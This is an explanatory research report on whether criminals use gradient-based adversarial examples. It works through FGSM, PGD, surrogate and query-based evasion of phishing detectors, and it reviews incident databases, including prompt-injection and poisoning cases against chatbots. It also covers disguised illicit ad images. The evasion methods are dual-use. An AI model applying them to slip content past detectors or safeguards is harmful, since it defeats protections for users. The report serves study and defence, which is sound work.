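# Do real attackers use gradient-based adversarial examples? Evidence from incident databases and working phishing detectors

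## What is a gradient-based adversarial example, and how does it differ from other evasion?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the textbook case, faint noise added to a photograph makes an image classifier give the wrong label, though a person notices no difference. Researchers normally compute that noise from the model's gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes as each part of the input changes. An example made this way is called gradient-based. Research on the subject grew quickly after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep neural networks have this weakness, and there are now thousands of papers on it.

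Researchers often justify work on adversarial examples by its relevance to security. Companies use machine learning to block phishing pages, spam and malware, and attackers earn money only if these get through. Yet Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers rely on simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore given the academic attacks low priority. Judging this claim requires knowing what a gradient attack involves and which of its requirements a criminal could meet.

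### From a web page to a score

A detector is the whole system that decides whether to block an input, and the machine-learning model is only one part of it. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) describes the usual arrangement for phishing websites. A preprocessing step turns the page into features, which are numbers such as the length of the web address or the share of links that lead to other sites. The model takes these features and returns a verdict. Some detectors work from a screenshot instead, and their models take the brightness values of the pixels as input.

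A detector usually gives each input a confidence score, which estimates how likely the input is to be malicious, and blocks inputs that score above a threshold. Some companies have human analysts triage inputs that score too close to the threshold for an automatic decision. Evasion means getting a malicious input past a detector that is already in use. Corrupting the data a model learns from is a different attack, called poisoning.

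A toy model with three features shows the arithmetic. Let the first feature be the share of a page's links that lead to other sites, the second the age of its web domain on a scale from 0 to 1, and the third the share of form fields that ask for a secret such as a password. The model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest in common use. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant (the bias), and squeezes the sum $z$, called the logit, into the range from 0 to 1:

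$$z = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the weights are (2, −1, 3) and the bias is −1, outside links and requests for secrets raise the score, and an older domain lowers it. A page with features (0.6, 0.2, 0.3) has a logit of 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9, which gives a score of 0.71. The detector blocks the page because its score is above the threshold of 0.5.

### Following the gradient

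For this page, the gradient of the score is (0.41, −0.21, 0.62). Each entry is the slope of the score with respect to one feature, so raising the first feature by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.004. Engineers use similar gradients to adjust a model's weights during training, but the attacker leaves the weights fixed and changes the data instead.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method. It works on the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on an input $x$ whose true label is $y$, and it raises the loss in a single step:

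$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker allows to any one feature. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every feature moves up or down by the full $\varepsilon$. For a page whose true label is "phishing", raising the loss means lowering the score, so the toy attacker moves each feature against the gradient of the score. With a step of 0.2, the features become (0.4, 0.4, 0.1), the logit falls to −0.3 and the score falls to 0.43. The detector now lets the page through, unless the detector's operator sends pages scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 to an analyst for triage.

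For logistic regression, no other change within the same limit increases the model's loss more than this one step. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99 per cent.

In a deep network the slopes themselves change as the input moves, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

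$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step length is $\alpha$, and $S$ is the set of changes that the attacker allows, for instance at most $\varepsilon$ per feature. The projection $\Pi$ returns any feature that has moved beyond the limit to the limit. In the toy model, with steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.2, the score drops to 0.57 and then to 0.43, and the projection undoes any further step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the method on real networks from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. For a given network and image, the runs ended at very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the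 method as the standard benchmark for testing defences.

The toy page needed large changes because it had only three features, whereas a picture has thousands. Suppose a linear model reads 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of size 0.01, and the attacker uses the sign of the gradient to change every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the logit. That is under three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Each change lowers the logit by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, enough to take the score of 0.71 down to about 0.48. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the logit by only about 0.01, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel.

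Goodfellow and colleagues used this sum to explain adversarial examples in general, arguing that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are more non-linear along the direction of the sign method than along random directions, the opposite of what this explanation requires. The pixel arithmetic is therefore exact for linear models but only suggestive for deep ones, although the attack works on both.

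### Where an attacker gets the gradient

An outsider who has the model, including its weights, can compute $\nabla_x L$ directly with standard software and little computing power. Anyone can do this with a published model. Some commercial models are nearly as exposed because they ship inside a product. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sun and others in which 41 per cent of mobile apps with machine learning did nothing to protect their models. If a firm runs its detector on its own servers, an outsider can't get the model itself without a break-in or a disloyal employee.

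Failing that, the attacker can build a surrogate model and compute adversarial examples against it. These often work on the target too, which researchers call transfer. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this using only the labels the target returned. They sent it a handful of inputs and trained a surrogate network on the resulting labels. They then used the surrogate's gradients to pick new inputs in the directions where its output changed fastest, had the target label these too, and retrained. After several rounds, they computed adversarial examples on the surrogate and submitted them to the target. A model hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24 per cent of them; in similar trials, the rates were 96.19 per cent for a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94 per cent for one hosted by Google.

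The attacker in this scheme must be able to query the target and train a model, but he doesn't need confidence scores or knowledge of the target's design. If he has his own labelled dataset, he can skip the queries and train the surrogate offline, so the target's owner sees nothing until the finished input arrives. He can't be sure the input will work, because the surrogate may differ from the target in a way that matters to the attack.

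The remaining way is to estimate the target's own gradient by sending it inputs, called queries, and observing its responses. The toy model needs four queries, one for the page as it stands and one for each feature after a small nudge. Raising the first feature by 0.01 lifts the score from 0.7109 to 0.7150, and dividing the difference by 0.01 gives the slope of 0.41. For an image of 10,000 pixels, the same procedure takes 10,001 queries per step. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reduced that number by nudging many pixels at once in random directions and using the estimated gradient in projected gradient descent. The method fooled Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. According to *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019), producing one such image takes about 170 estimation steps and 20,000 queries.

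Query attacks require the most from the target's owner, who must return informative output and tolerate the traffic. The queries for one estimate also closely resemble each other, which can help a defender detect them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes a defence based on query history, then examines how an attacker might disguise the queries. Many security products give no direct answer. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues call a system invisible when outsiders cannot readily tell whether it acted, when, or why. To get feedback from the commercial phishing detector they studied, an attacker would have had to subscribe to the product, fetch his own page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist, which would be impractical to repeat 20,000 times.

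(Papers often call full access "white-box" and its absence "black-box". The labels are unreliable: Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues found "white-box" attackers who know the training data in one paper and not in the next.)

### Changing the numbers and changing the page

So far the attacker has adjusted features directly. A phisher can change them only by editing a web page, which must still load, look like the bank's and collect the password.

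Some of the changes in the toy attack are harder to make than others. The attacker can easily lower the share of outside links from 0.6 to 0.4 by adding ten internal links to a page with 12 outside links among 20. To make the domain look older, he must wait or acquire an older domain. To lower the share of fields that ask for secrets from 0.3 to 0.1, he must either drop most of the fields he wants victims to fill in or add twenty harmless fields to a ten-field form, and a form with thirty fields will make people suspicious. He could hide the extra fields, but detectors may check for hidden fields too.

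Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) gave the standard formulation of this difficulty in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They distinguish the feature space, which contains the numerical values the model uses, from the problem space of real objects such as programs and documents. A gradient attack produces a list of desired feature values, but often no procedure exists for turning that list back into a working object, which they call the inverse feature-mapping problem. A real attack must use only the transformations available to the attacker, preserve what the object does, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive processing that involves no machine learning, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

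Gradient-based attacks are easiest on images because the step from pixels to a network's internal features is smooth, so the gradient passes through it to the pixels. With web code, that step may not be smooth. *Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) lists the features of one widely studied family of phishing detectors, including the ratio of external elements to all elements on the page. The detector converts this ratio to +1 (probably phishing) if it is above 0.30, −1 (probably benign) if it is below 0.15, and 0 otherwise. If the toy page's 20 links are the only elements that count, the ten added links lower the ratio from 0.6 to 0.4, and the value stays at +1. Ten more lower the ratio to 0.30 and change the value to 0, but the phisher must add 61 in all to reach −1. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient computed there gives no information.

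An edit meant to improve one feature can also affect others. Another feature on the same list treats internal text links as suspicious, so links added to improve the first ratio can worsen the second. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. They can defeat an attack. Montaruli and colleagues point out that some of the easy page edits in the earlier *SpacePhish* experiments made phishing pages look more malicious to certain detectors.

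Attacks on real objects are still possible. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked Android malware detectors by automatically transplanting code from one program into another. In experiments using a dataset of 170,000 apps, the attack evaded both a leading research classifier and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. *PAD* (2023), a paper on malware detection, acknowledges that gradients cannot be applied directly to a program, but reports that an approximate translation from features back to code works well enough, with little loss from side effects in preliminary tests.

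Apruzzese and colleagues raise a different objection in *SpacePhish*. They argue that the inverse mapping does not matter to an attacker who can write to the detector's own memory, for example on a hijacked computer with a phishing filter installed, because he can set the features to whatever he likes. This is correct, and it answers the charge that much of the older research is unrealistic. But such an attack is still unlikely, because a phisher normally controls his own page and rarely controls the machine that runs the detector. *SpacePhish* also says that gaining access to the detector's inner stages takes far more resources.

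Montaruli and colleagues built an automated, optimised attack that uses no gradients, not even estimated ones. They wrote 14 new edits to a page's code that change neither its function nor its appearance, then used a search program to try combinations of edits and keep those that lowered the detector's confidence score. Thirty queries were enough to evade the research detectors they tested.

### Broad and narrow senses

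Whether the pages that Montaruli and colleagues produced are "adversarial examples" depends on the definition. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. It notes that much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a small and preferably invisible change to an input that the model had handled correctly.

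The narrower meaning came more from the research problem than from the situations criminals face. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes the usual set-up, a clean image plus a change of limited size, as a "toy game" that is valuable for basic research because it is clear and hard to win. Few real attackers have to work within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. He can crop the picture or film a television screen, and he has no reason to keep the change small because his viewers do not mind seeing it.

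The size of a change also doesn't show whether the attacker used a gradient. An attacker can use one to compute a large, conspicuous patch, or can swap two letters in a company's name without computing anything. Suppose a detector blocks a phishing page, and the phisher blurs the bank's logo, uploads the page again and gets through. The blurred page is an adversarial example in the broad sense. It also meets the formal definition that Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues give in an appendix, which requires that the model classify the original correctly, that the alteration leave the true label unchanged, and that the model get the altered version wrong. But it is not a gradient-based adversarial example, because the phisher computed no gradient. A vendor who cites blurred logos as adversarial examples "in the wild" and an academic who replies that nobody has found one may agree on every fact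 and simply be using the term in different senses. The claim that real attackers don't compute gradients concerns only the gradient-based sense, so blurred logos can't refute it, however common they are.

### What counts as evidence of use

Most published attacks, including the Android and web-page experiments above, are laboratory demonstrations. The researchers choose the model, the data and how much access the attacker has, and the result shows that an attack can succeed under those conditions.

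When people test a live product with permission and no harmful intent, the result is stronger evidence than a laboratory test, because the product has preprocessing, rate limits and hidden components that a laboratory copy leaves out. The Google Cloud Vision attack comes close to this kind of test, since researchers attacked a commercial service in operation. The trials by Papernot and colleagues are weaker evidence because the team had created the target models under its own accounts, although the hosting platforms were commercial. The team informed all three companies. Even a flawless test of this kind does not show whether anyone with something to gain would go to the same trouble.

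Only a malicious attack on a system whose owner has not agreed to it can show what real attackers do. Showing that the attacker used gradients also requires evidence of the method, and an altered page or image seldom reveals how it was made. Code on a seized computer might reveal this, as might a log of thousands of nearly identical queries. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove the method from the altered input alone, and remark that complete certainty would require asking the attacker.

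## What do AI incident databases record about attacks on models?

Several public databases collect cases in which AI systems failed, caused harm or came under attack. Most entries concern events outside the laboratory, so the databases are an obvious place to look for criminals who use gradients. Researchers have searched them several times since 2022. They found people who reworded posts to get past filters, flooded a site with versions of a banned video and typed hostile instructions to a chatbot, but no malicious attack that was recorded as using gradients. The strength of this evidence depends on how entries reach the databases and what the researchers searched for.

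### How an attack becomes an entry

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), to which contributors send reports, mostly from the press. An AIID incident is an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a survey by Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues of sources on threats to AI. By March 2026 AIID had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to an MIT tracker that the survey cites.

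This definition does not require an attacker. Typical entries include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest to which facial recognition contributed. An attack qualifies if it did harm or nearly did, but it is recorded only if someone noticed it and thought it worth writing about. A phishing page that gets past a filter and collects a dozen passwords does harm, but newspapers are unlikely to cover it. The entries also contain little about method. Nearly all name the system, the organisation that deployed it and the people it harmed, but the fields for the attacker's intent and the technical cause of the failure are optional, and most reports lack them.

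The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) database covers controversies as well as incidents, and its entries need not involve AI. It had about 1,400 entries in early 2024, when AIID covered about 650 incidents, according to Tuovinen and Halunen's *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is more relevant in principle, because it collects weaknesses that could make an AI system fail, and its classification has a category for adversarial examples. But an entry describing a weakness doesn't show that anyone has exploited it. Krawczyk and colleagues counted only 40 "vulnerabilities" (general kinds of failure), none newer than 2023, and ten "reports" (single examples). Tuovinen and Halunen found one case filed as both a vulnerability and a report, an entry whose details were placeholder text, and another about ChatGPT's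 failure to follow instructions on wording. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, AVID also concentrates on flaws that arise during development, whereas evasion happens to a detector already in use.

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS illustrates the techniques with case studies. Some are incidents and others are exercises in which researchers attacked a system to show that they could, so counting every case as a crime would give too high a total. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) describes 26 ATLAS cases from 2016 to 2024 as real-world incidents, but one of them is Morris II, a self-spreading attack on AI assistants that researchers wrote as a demonstration. Researchers also carried out the attacks on Cylance's malware detector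 and Proofpoint's email filter that ATLAS describes.

### Two searches

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched AIID, which then held over 1,600 reports, for evidence of adversarial examples. The keyword "evasion" gave two results and "adversarial machine learning" gave six, so together they matched at most eight reports, about 0.5 per cent of the collection. Their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, concludes that apparently only a limited number of reported incidents involve the attacks typical of research papers. In the slides for their February 2023 conference talk, they went further and wrote that they could not find any evidence in AIID of real incidents stemming from adversarial examples or gradient computations. Their answer in the slides to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)."

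The eight results do not contradict the finding of no evidence, because a report can contain a phrase without describing that kind of attack. The choice of keywords is a bigger problem. Researchers use the terms "evasion" and "adversarial machine learning", but a journalist writing about a fooled filter is more likely to say that someone "tricked" it or "slipped past" it. A search for the technical terms will therefore find news stories about academic work more easily than stories about crime. The search is also old, and the number of reports in AIID has more than tripled since.

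Tuovinen and Halunen searched more widely in November 2023. They used four AI collections: AIID, AIAAIC, AVID and Where in the World is AI?, a map of helpful and harmful uses. They also searched two general computer security collections, the European Repository of Cyber Incidents and the American agency CISA's catalogue of software flaws that attackers have exploited. They did not search ATLAS.

In AIID and AIAAIC they looked for words that suggest malice, such as "adversarial", "attack", "breach", "exploit" and "hack". In the general collections, where nearly every entry involves malice, they looked for words that suggest an AI target, such as "model", "poison" and "prompt". They treated every entry in AVID as a candidate, along with every case on the map that was not marked as helpful. They then read the candidates and judged them by four criteria:

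- **Incident.** The entry rests on a reliable report of a real event.
- **Intrusion.** Someone deliberately exploited a weakness in the system.
- **Impact.** The event caused demonstrable harm.
- **Intelligence.** The weakness was specifically in an AI component. An ordinary software flaw in an AI system does not count.

Six incidents met all four criteria. Another 27 met three fully and one partly, and most of these were demonstrations by people with no malicious intent. Eight more might have qualified, but their entries lacked the necessary detail, sometimes because they only linked to a paywalled article. None of these 41 incidents came from the two general security collections.

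Some of the partly and possibly relevant cases, such as evasion of malware detectors and spam filters, resemble the attacks in research papers. But several involved very simple methods. A flat photograph fooled basic facial recognition, and identical twins have reportedly fooled both face and voice recognition without altering any input.

### The six incidents

Two of the six were attacks on bots that talked to the public on Twitter. Microsoft's Tay learned from its conversations, and trolls set out to make it produce inflammatory replies, which exposed other users to hate speech. This was poisoning rather than evasion. The remoteli.io bot used a language model to answer messages, and people found that they could make it obey instructions just by writing them into their messages in ordinary sentences. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places commands in text that a language model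 was only supposed to process.

Two others involved evading content moderation. During the COVID pandemic, people made small, deliberate changes to posts containing disinformation so that Facebook's filtering algorithms would miss them. This is the closest of the six to a textbook adversarial attack, and the altered posts were adversarial examples in the broad sense. But people can reword a post by hand, and Tuovinen and Halunen mention no computation in their summary.

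In the TikTok case, a large coordinated group uploaded many different versions of a video of a suicide, and some reached users despite the platform's automatic moderation. These versions, too, may count as adversarial examples in the broad sense. The group could have learned about the detector by watching which versions got through, as an attacker does when estimating a gradient from queries. But it could also have succeeded without learning anything, by uploading so many versions that the moderation system missed a few.

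The Chinese case is the only one of the six with a recorded financial gain. Attackers used a camera hijack to get into a local government's tax system, which controlled access with facial recognition, and acquired $77 million through fraudulent invoices. In a camera hijack, the attacker replaces the live view with prepared pictures or video. If the pictures showed an authorised person's face, the recognition model may have identified it correctly. They would then not be adversarial examples even in the broad sense, because the failure would be that the system accepted a false camera feed. If a separate model was supposed to check that a live person was present and wrongly accepted the video, the case is closer to an adversarial example. Nothing in the summary suggests that the attackers used gradients.

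The PyTorch incident does not belong on the list. PyTorch is a software library for building machine-learning models. Attackers replaced one of the packages it depends on with a file containing malicious code, and an unknown number of people downloaded the file from PyPI, the public store of Python software. Tuovinen and Halunen say the incident meets their "intelligence" criterion because PyTorch is widely used for machine learning. That makes it likely that many of the victims worked on AI, but it does not show a weakness in an AI component. The same attack would have worked on a library for drawing charts, and their own criterion excludes ordinary vulnerabilities in AI systems. It is also doubtful whether the incident meets the impact criterion, since even a known number of downloads would not establish what harm followed.

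Without PyTorch, five incidents remain. Only in the Facebook and TikTok cases did attackers clearly alter content to evade detection, and in both they wanted to spread something the platform had banned. There is no documented use of gradients in any of the five.

### Why there are so few

Tuovinen and Halunen offer four explanations for the small number and assume all of them contribute. Attackers may rarely exploit weaknesses in AI. Victims may keep quiet, for example to protect their reputation. Reports may exist elsewhere, such as in security companies' internal records. Or the databases may contain relevant entries that use words the search did not include.

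The victim may also never find out about an attack, especially an evasion attack. When an attacker gets a malicious page or file past a detector, the detector raises no alarm, and its owner learns of the failure only if someone complains or an analyst happens to look. Even then, the owner may record a missed phishing page without asking why the model missed it.

These losses multiply. If $N$ is the number of attacks that took place, the expected number of search results is

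$$H = N \times p_{\text{noticed}} \times p_{\text{reported}} \times p_{\text{included}} \times p_{\text{found}}$$

where each $p$ is the share of cases that survives that step. Nobody knows these shares, but some invented ones show how the sum behaves. Suppose that victims notice one attack in five, that someone publishes one in ten of those, that half of the published cases enter a database and that a search finds half of the entries. Then one attack in 200 turns up. If there had been 100 attacks, the expected number of results would be 0.5, and the chance of finding none at all would be about 61 per cent, assuming that the attacks are independent. With 600 attacks the expected number is 3, and the chance of finding none falls to 5 per cent. On these figures an empty search is good evidence against 600 attacks and almost no evidence against 100.

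An empty search is even weaker evidence about gradient-based attacks, because an entry must also contain enough technical detail to reveal the method. If one entry in ten did, about 6,000 attacks, rather than 600, would have to occur for an empty search to be equally surprising.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because journalists and researchers like stories about fooled AI. Tuovinen and Halunen warn that reports on self-driving cars are common in their results partly because such cars attract so much attention, so the number of reports is weak evidence of how vulnerable the cars are. A security company that caught a criminal computing gradients would have good reason to publish, because thousands of papers have predicted such attacks. The share of *recognised* cases that reach the public may therefore well be high. The weak point is recognising attacks in the first place, which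 a larger database would not improve.

Despite these gaps, the record is good enough to test bold claims. Apruzzese and colleagues recall that in 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that about 30 per cent of cyberattacks would use training-data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study that counted 11,497 cybersecurity incidents worldwide between October 2023 and March 2025. Thirty per cent of those would be about 3,450. Tuovinen and Halunen found 41 candidates from all years, including demonstrations and doubtful cases. The comparison is rough because the two counts used different sources and periods. But general under-reporting can't explain a gap this large, because the 11,497 incidents were also only the reported ones. Attacks on models may go unrecognised somewhat more often than other attacks, but nearly all of them would have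 to go unrecognised to explain the gap. In Tuovinen and Halunen's own reading, attacks on AI weaknesses do not yet account for any appreciable fraction of the cost of cybercrime, which one estimate puts at around ten trillion dollars a year.

### Larger counts since 2023

Later counts are much higher. Foundjem and colleagues used a program to search AIID entries from 2003 to 2024 for keywords, including "attack", by matching exact text patterns and measuring similarity of wording. They then verified each result by reading the descriptions. They found 254 "attacks" dated from 2018 to 2024, over forty times the six incidents that met all of Tuovinen and Halunen's criteria.

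"Attack" is a poor keyword for finding attempts to fool a model, because it also fits drone strikes and political smears. Foundjem and colleagues used only 12 AIID cases in their final set of scenarios, and the titles show that at least four of these involve technology used as a weapon or a tool of deception, with nobody attacking a model. In one, a drone may have attacked Libyan fighters without human control. In another, fraudsters cloned a company director's voice to steal $35 million from a bank. The other two concern political manipulation on social media, one in India and one by a pro-Russian network.

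A fifth is the theft of $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund run by code on a blockchain, for which the study lists no model. In a sixth, poachers got past the high-tech security of a South African park and killed four rhinos. Three are cases of prompt injection, and one of them, about a Twitter bot, appears to be the remoteli.io incident again. Two are about research on Tesla's Autopilot, including the finding that three small stickers at an intersection could make the car swerve into the wrong lane. The last is a research paper on fooling language models, and the only one of the 12 with "adversarial examples" in its title, where the examples are described as "handcrafted".

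The study's summary nevertheless lists gradient-based attacks among the dominant techniques. This may reflect how often researchers write about them rather than how often criminals use them. Foundjem and colleagues describe their 93 scenarios as real-world attacks, but 55 come from academic papers, including one on Parseval networks, a method for making models harder to fool.

The survey by Krawczyk and colleagues mentions an analysis of 500 adversarial attacks from a dataset named after MITRE ATLAS. It found that 53.6 per cent targeted weaknesses in the model, 35.2 per cent weaknesses in the data and 11.2 per cent weaknesses in deployment. Foundjem and colleagues drew only 26 case studies from ATLAS, so most of the 500 records can't be documented ATLAS cases, and the percentages don't measure how often criminals attack models. Krawczyk and colleagues rate ATLAS and AIID as the most mature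 and reliable sources of their kind, but say the available sources are still incomplete.

The largest recent collection comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of security risks. In August 2026 it released a new list of the ten main risks for applications built on large language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares practitioners' votes on these risks with 6,639 labelled records, which it calls incidents. Of these records, 6,297 (about 95 per cent) come from three databases of software vulnerabilities, and the other 342 come from AIAAIC.

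A record in a vulnerability database normally describes a flaw and how to fix it. Attackers may never have exploited the flaw, so most of these "incidents" would fail Tuovinen and Halunen's criterion of impact. The categories are also unsuitable here because all 20 describe risks of language models. An attack that evaded a screenshot-based phishing filter would fit none of them. Lambros and Wilson's labelling would put it out of scope, with the 2,394 records that include biased hiring tools and mistaken facial recognition. Even in a corpus this large, an absence of gradient attacks would therefore be only weak evidence that attackers don't use them.

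Lambros and Wilson found only weak agreement between the practitioners' ranking of risks and the ranking derived from the records. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The value was 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it ranked twelfth in the records. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies defend against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks become public. They also point to newer threats, such as planting false information in an AI system's long-term memory, which practitioners ranked fourth but which hardly appears in the records. We therefore can't tell from a scarcity of public records whether specialists have good reason to worry about an attack.

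They also measured their labelling errors, which few studies of this kind do. Three language models sorted the records into categories, and people checked samples. In the best categories, 93 per cent of the checked labels were right. The worst category covered attacks on the stores of numerical data that help a model look up documents. Only 13 per cent of its checked labels were right, so most of the records counted there probably don't belong. Tuovinen and Halunen avoided such errors by reading every candidate themselves, but they could not tell how many relevant entries their keywords had missed.

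### The phishing case in ATLAS

One ATLAS case, AML.CS0032, seems to answer this report's question directly. It concerns attempts to evade a commercial detector of phishing pages. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* reproduces the case, tags it "Incident" and lists the attacker as unknown. According to the summary, "adversarial examples were identified in the logs" of the detector. Readers might take this as a refutation of the slides by Apruzzese and colleagues, or as a second, independent confirmation of them if they looked only at the description of simple tricks.

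The ATLAS phishing case appears to come from the study by Apruzzese and colleagues. Both list the same eleven strategies for disguising a phishing page, with the same number of pages for each, from 25 with an altered style of company name down to 3 with masking. Two separate investigations would not produce identical figures throughout, so the study and the ATLAS case should be counted as one piece of evidence.

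The apparent contradiction comes from the two senses of "adversarial example". The case must be using the broad sense, since it describes the strategies as ways of "manually modifying logos", whereas the slides referred to the kind of attacks found in research papers. If anything, "manually" is too definite, because Apruzzese and colleagues could not be certain how the attackers made the changes.

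Although the case is tagged "Incident" and involves real attackers and a real detector, it doesn't document a victim. According to PromptRiskDB's copy, the attackers evaded a model that compares a page's appearance with that of known brands, but other components of the system still identified the pages as phishing. The last two steps of the case, in which the attacker steals credentials and users suffer financial harm, describe what could happen if an evasion succeeded. By Tuovinen and Halunen's criteria, the case would be only partly relevant.

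## Which real cases outside phishing come closest to gradient-based attacks?

People who advertise pornography, gambling and drugs on Chinese social media have produced far more deliberately altered images than the incident databases record. Baidu Tieba, a large forum site, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service, both ban explicit pictures, so the advertisers disguise theirs to get them past automatic filters. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected 4,353 of these images for *Stealthy Porn* and looked for signs that the advertisers had used gradients, but found none. In the best-documented cases of gradient-based methods being used outside universities, the users are security testers and artists rather than criminals.

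### Disguised pictures in illicit advertising

Between March and August 2018, Yuan and colleagues downloaded 4,042,698 images, about 3.8 million from the busiest Tieba forums and 229,000 from comments under popular Weibo posts. Their program repeatedly checked the newest Tieba posts to download images before moderators deleted them.

They then searched the collection with their own detector, Malèna. It kept only images that contained text or a QR code, because an advertisement needs a contact address. It located the people in each image and judged each person separately from the background. This works because an advertiser can cover most of a picture with noise but must leave something visible to attract customers. Finally, the team ran the remaining images through four explicit-content filters, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept those that at least one filter missed.

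They sorted the alterations into seven kinds:

| Alteration | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering parts of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Overlaid texture, such as brickwork | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlay | 46 | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because advertisers combined methods, and 816 images had at least three kinds of alteration.

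Anyone with a photo editor can make these changes. Yuan and colleagues applied five of them, at four settings each, to 250 ordinary pornographic images and submitted the results to the Google and Yahoo filters. With suitable settings, all five made the images harder to detect. Rotating an image by 45 degrees evaded the filters better than rotating it by 90. A green tint worked better than a red one, probably because the filters look for skin colour.

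All four filters missed 35.6 per cent of the advertisers' images. The team had already excluded every image that all four filters caught, so this figure does not measure how often such advertising gets through.

The count of 4,353 is also uncertain. In a test on 500 labelled images, 91 per cent of those that Malèna flagged were disguised advertisements, but it also flagged 21 of the 250 images that were not. At that rate, it would have raised about 340,000 false alarms in the full collection. It flagged only 4,353 images there, so the 250 test images can't have been typical, and the 91 per cent may not apply to the full collection.

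### The search for gradients

Yuan and colleagues inspected all the images for nearly invisible changes that defeated all four filters, to see whether any advertiser had used the methods in research papers. They found none, then checked whether Malèna would have caught such images. They used a standard gradient method to compute 200 adversarial examples against Yahoo's filter. Yahoo's filter missed all 200, and Malèna caught 196. The researchers concluded that criminals probably relied on a fixed set of editing tricks rather than gradient descent.

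Yahoo had published its filter in 2017, so the advertisers could have computed gradients on it and hoped that the results would also fool the filters on Tieba and Weibo. The negative finding is therefore more informative than it would be for a detector hidden on a company's servers.

However, the inspection could recognise gradient-based changes only if they were nearly invisible, and advertisers have no need to make them that subtle. If an advertiser had computed noise from a gradient and made it strong enough to see, Yuan and colleagues would have counted the picture among the 2,130 with added noise, and their method could not have distinguished it from a picture with random noise. Their finding is therefore good evidence against the use of textbook, nearly invisible gradient-based examples in this trade, but much weaker evidence against the use of visible ones.

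Many of the images also come from the same advertisers. Yuan and colleagues grouped images that shared a picture or a contact address into campaigns, and the three largest contain 2,458 of the 4,353 images. In the largest, 1,238 of 1,325 images are variants of a single picture.

Nineteen campaigns had more than ten images each. If each represents one independent operator, and a share $s$ of all such operators use gradients, the chance that none of the 19 does is $(1-s)^{19}$. It falls to 5 per cent only when $s$ reaches about 15 per cent. So even if none of the 19 used gradients, roughly one in seven of all such operators still could. The sample may include more than 19 operators, because advertisers also seem to have stolen each other's pictures, which would merge several of them into one campaign.

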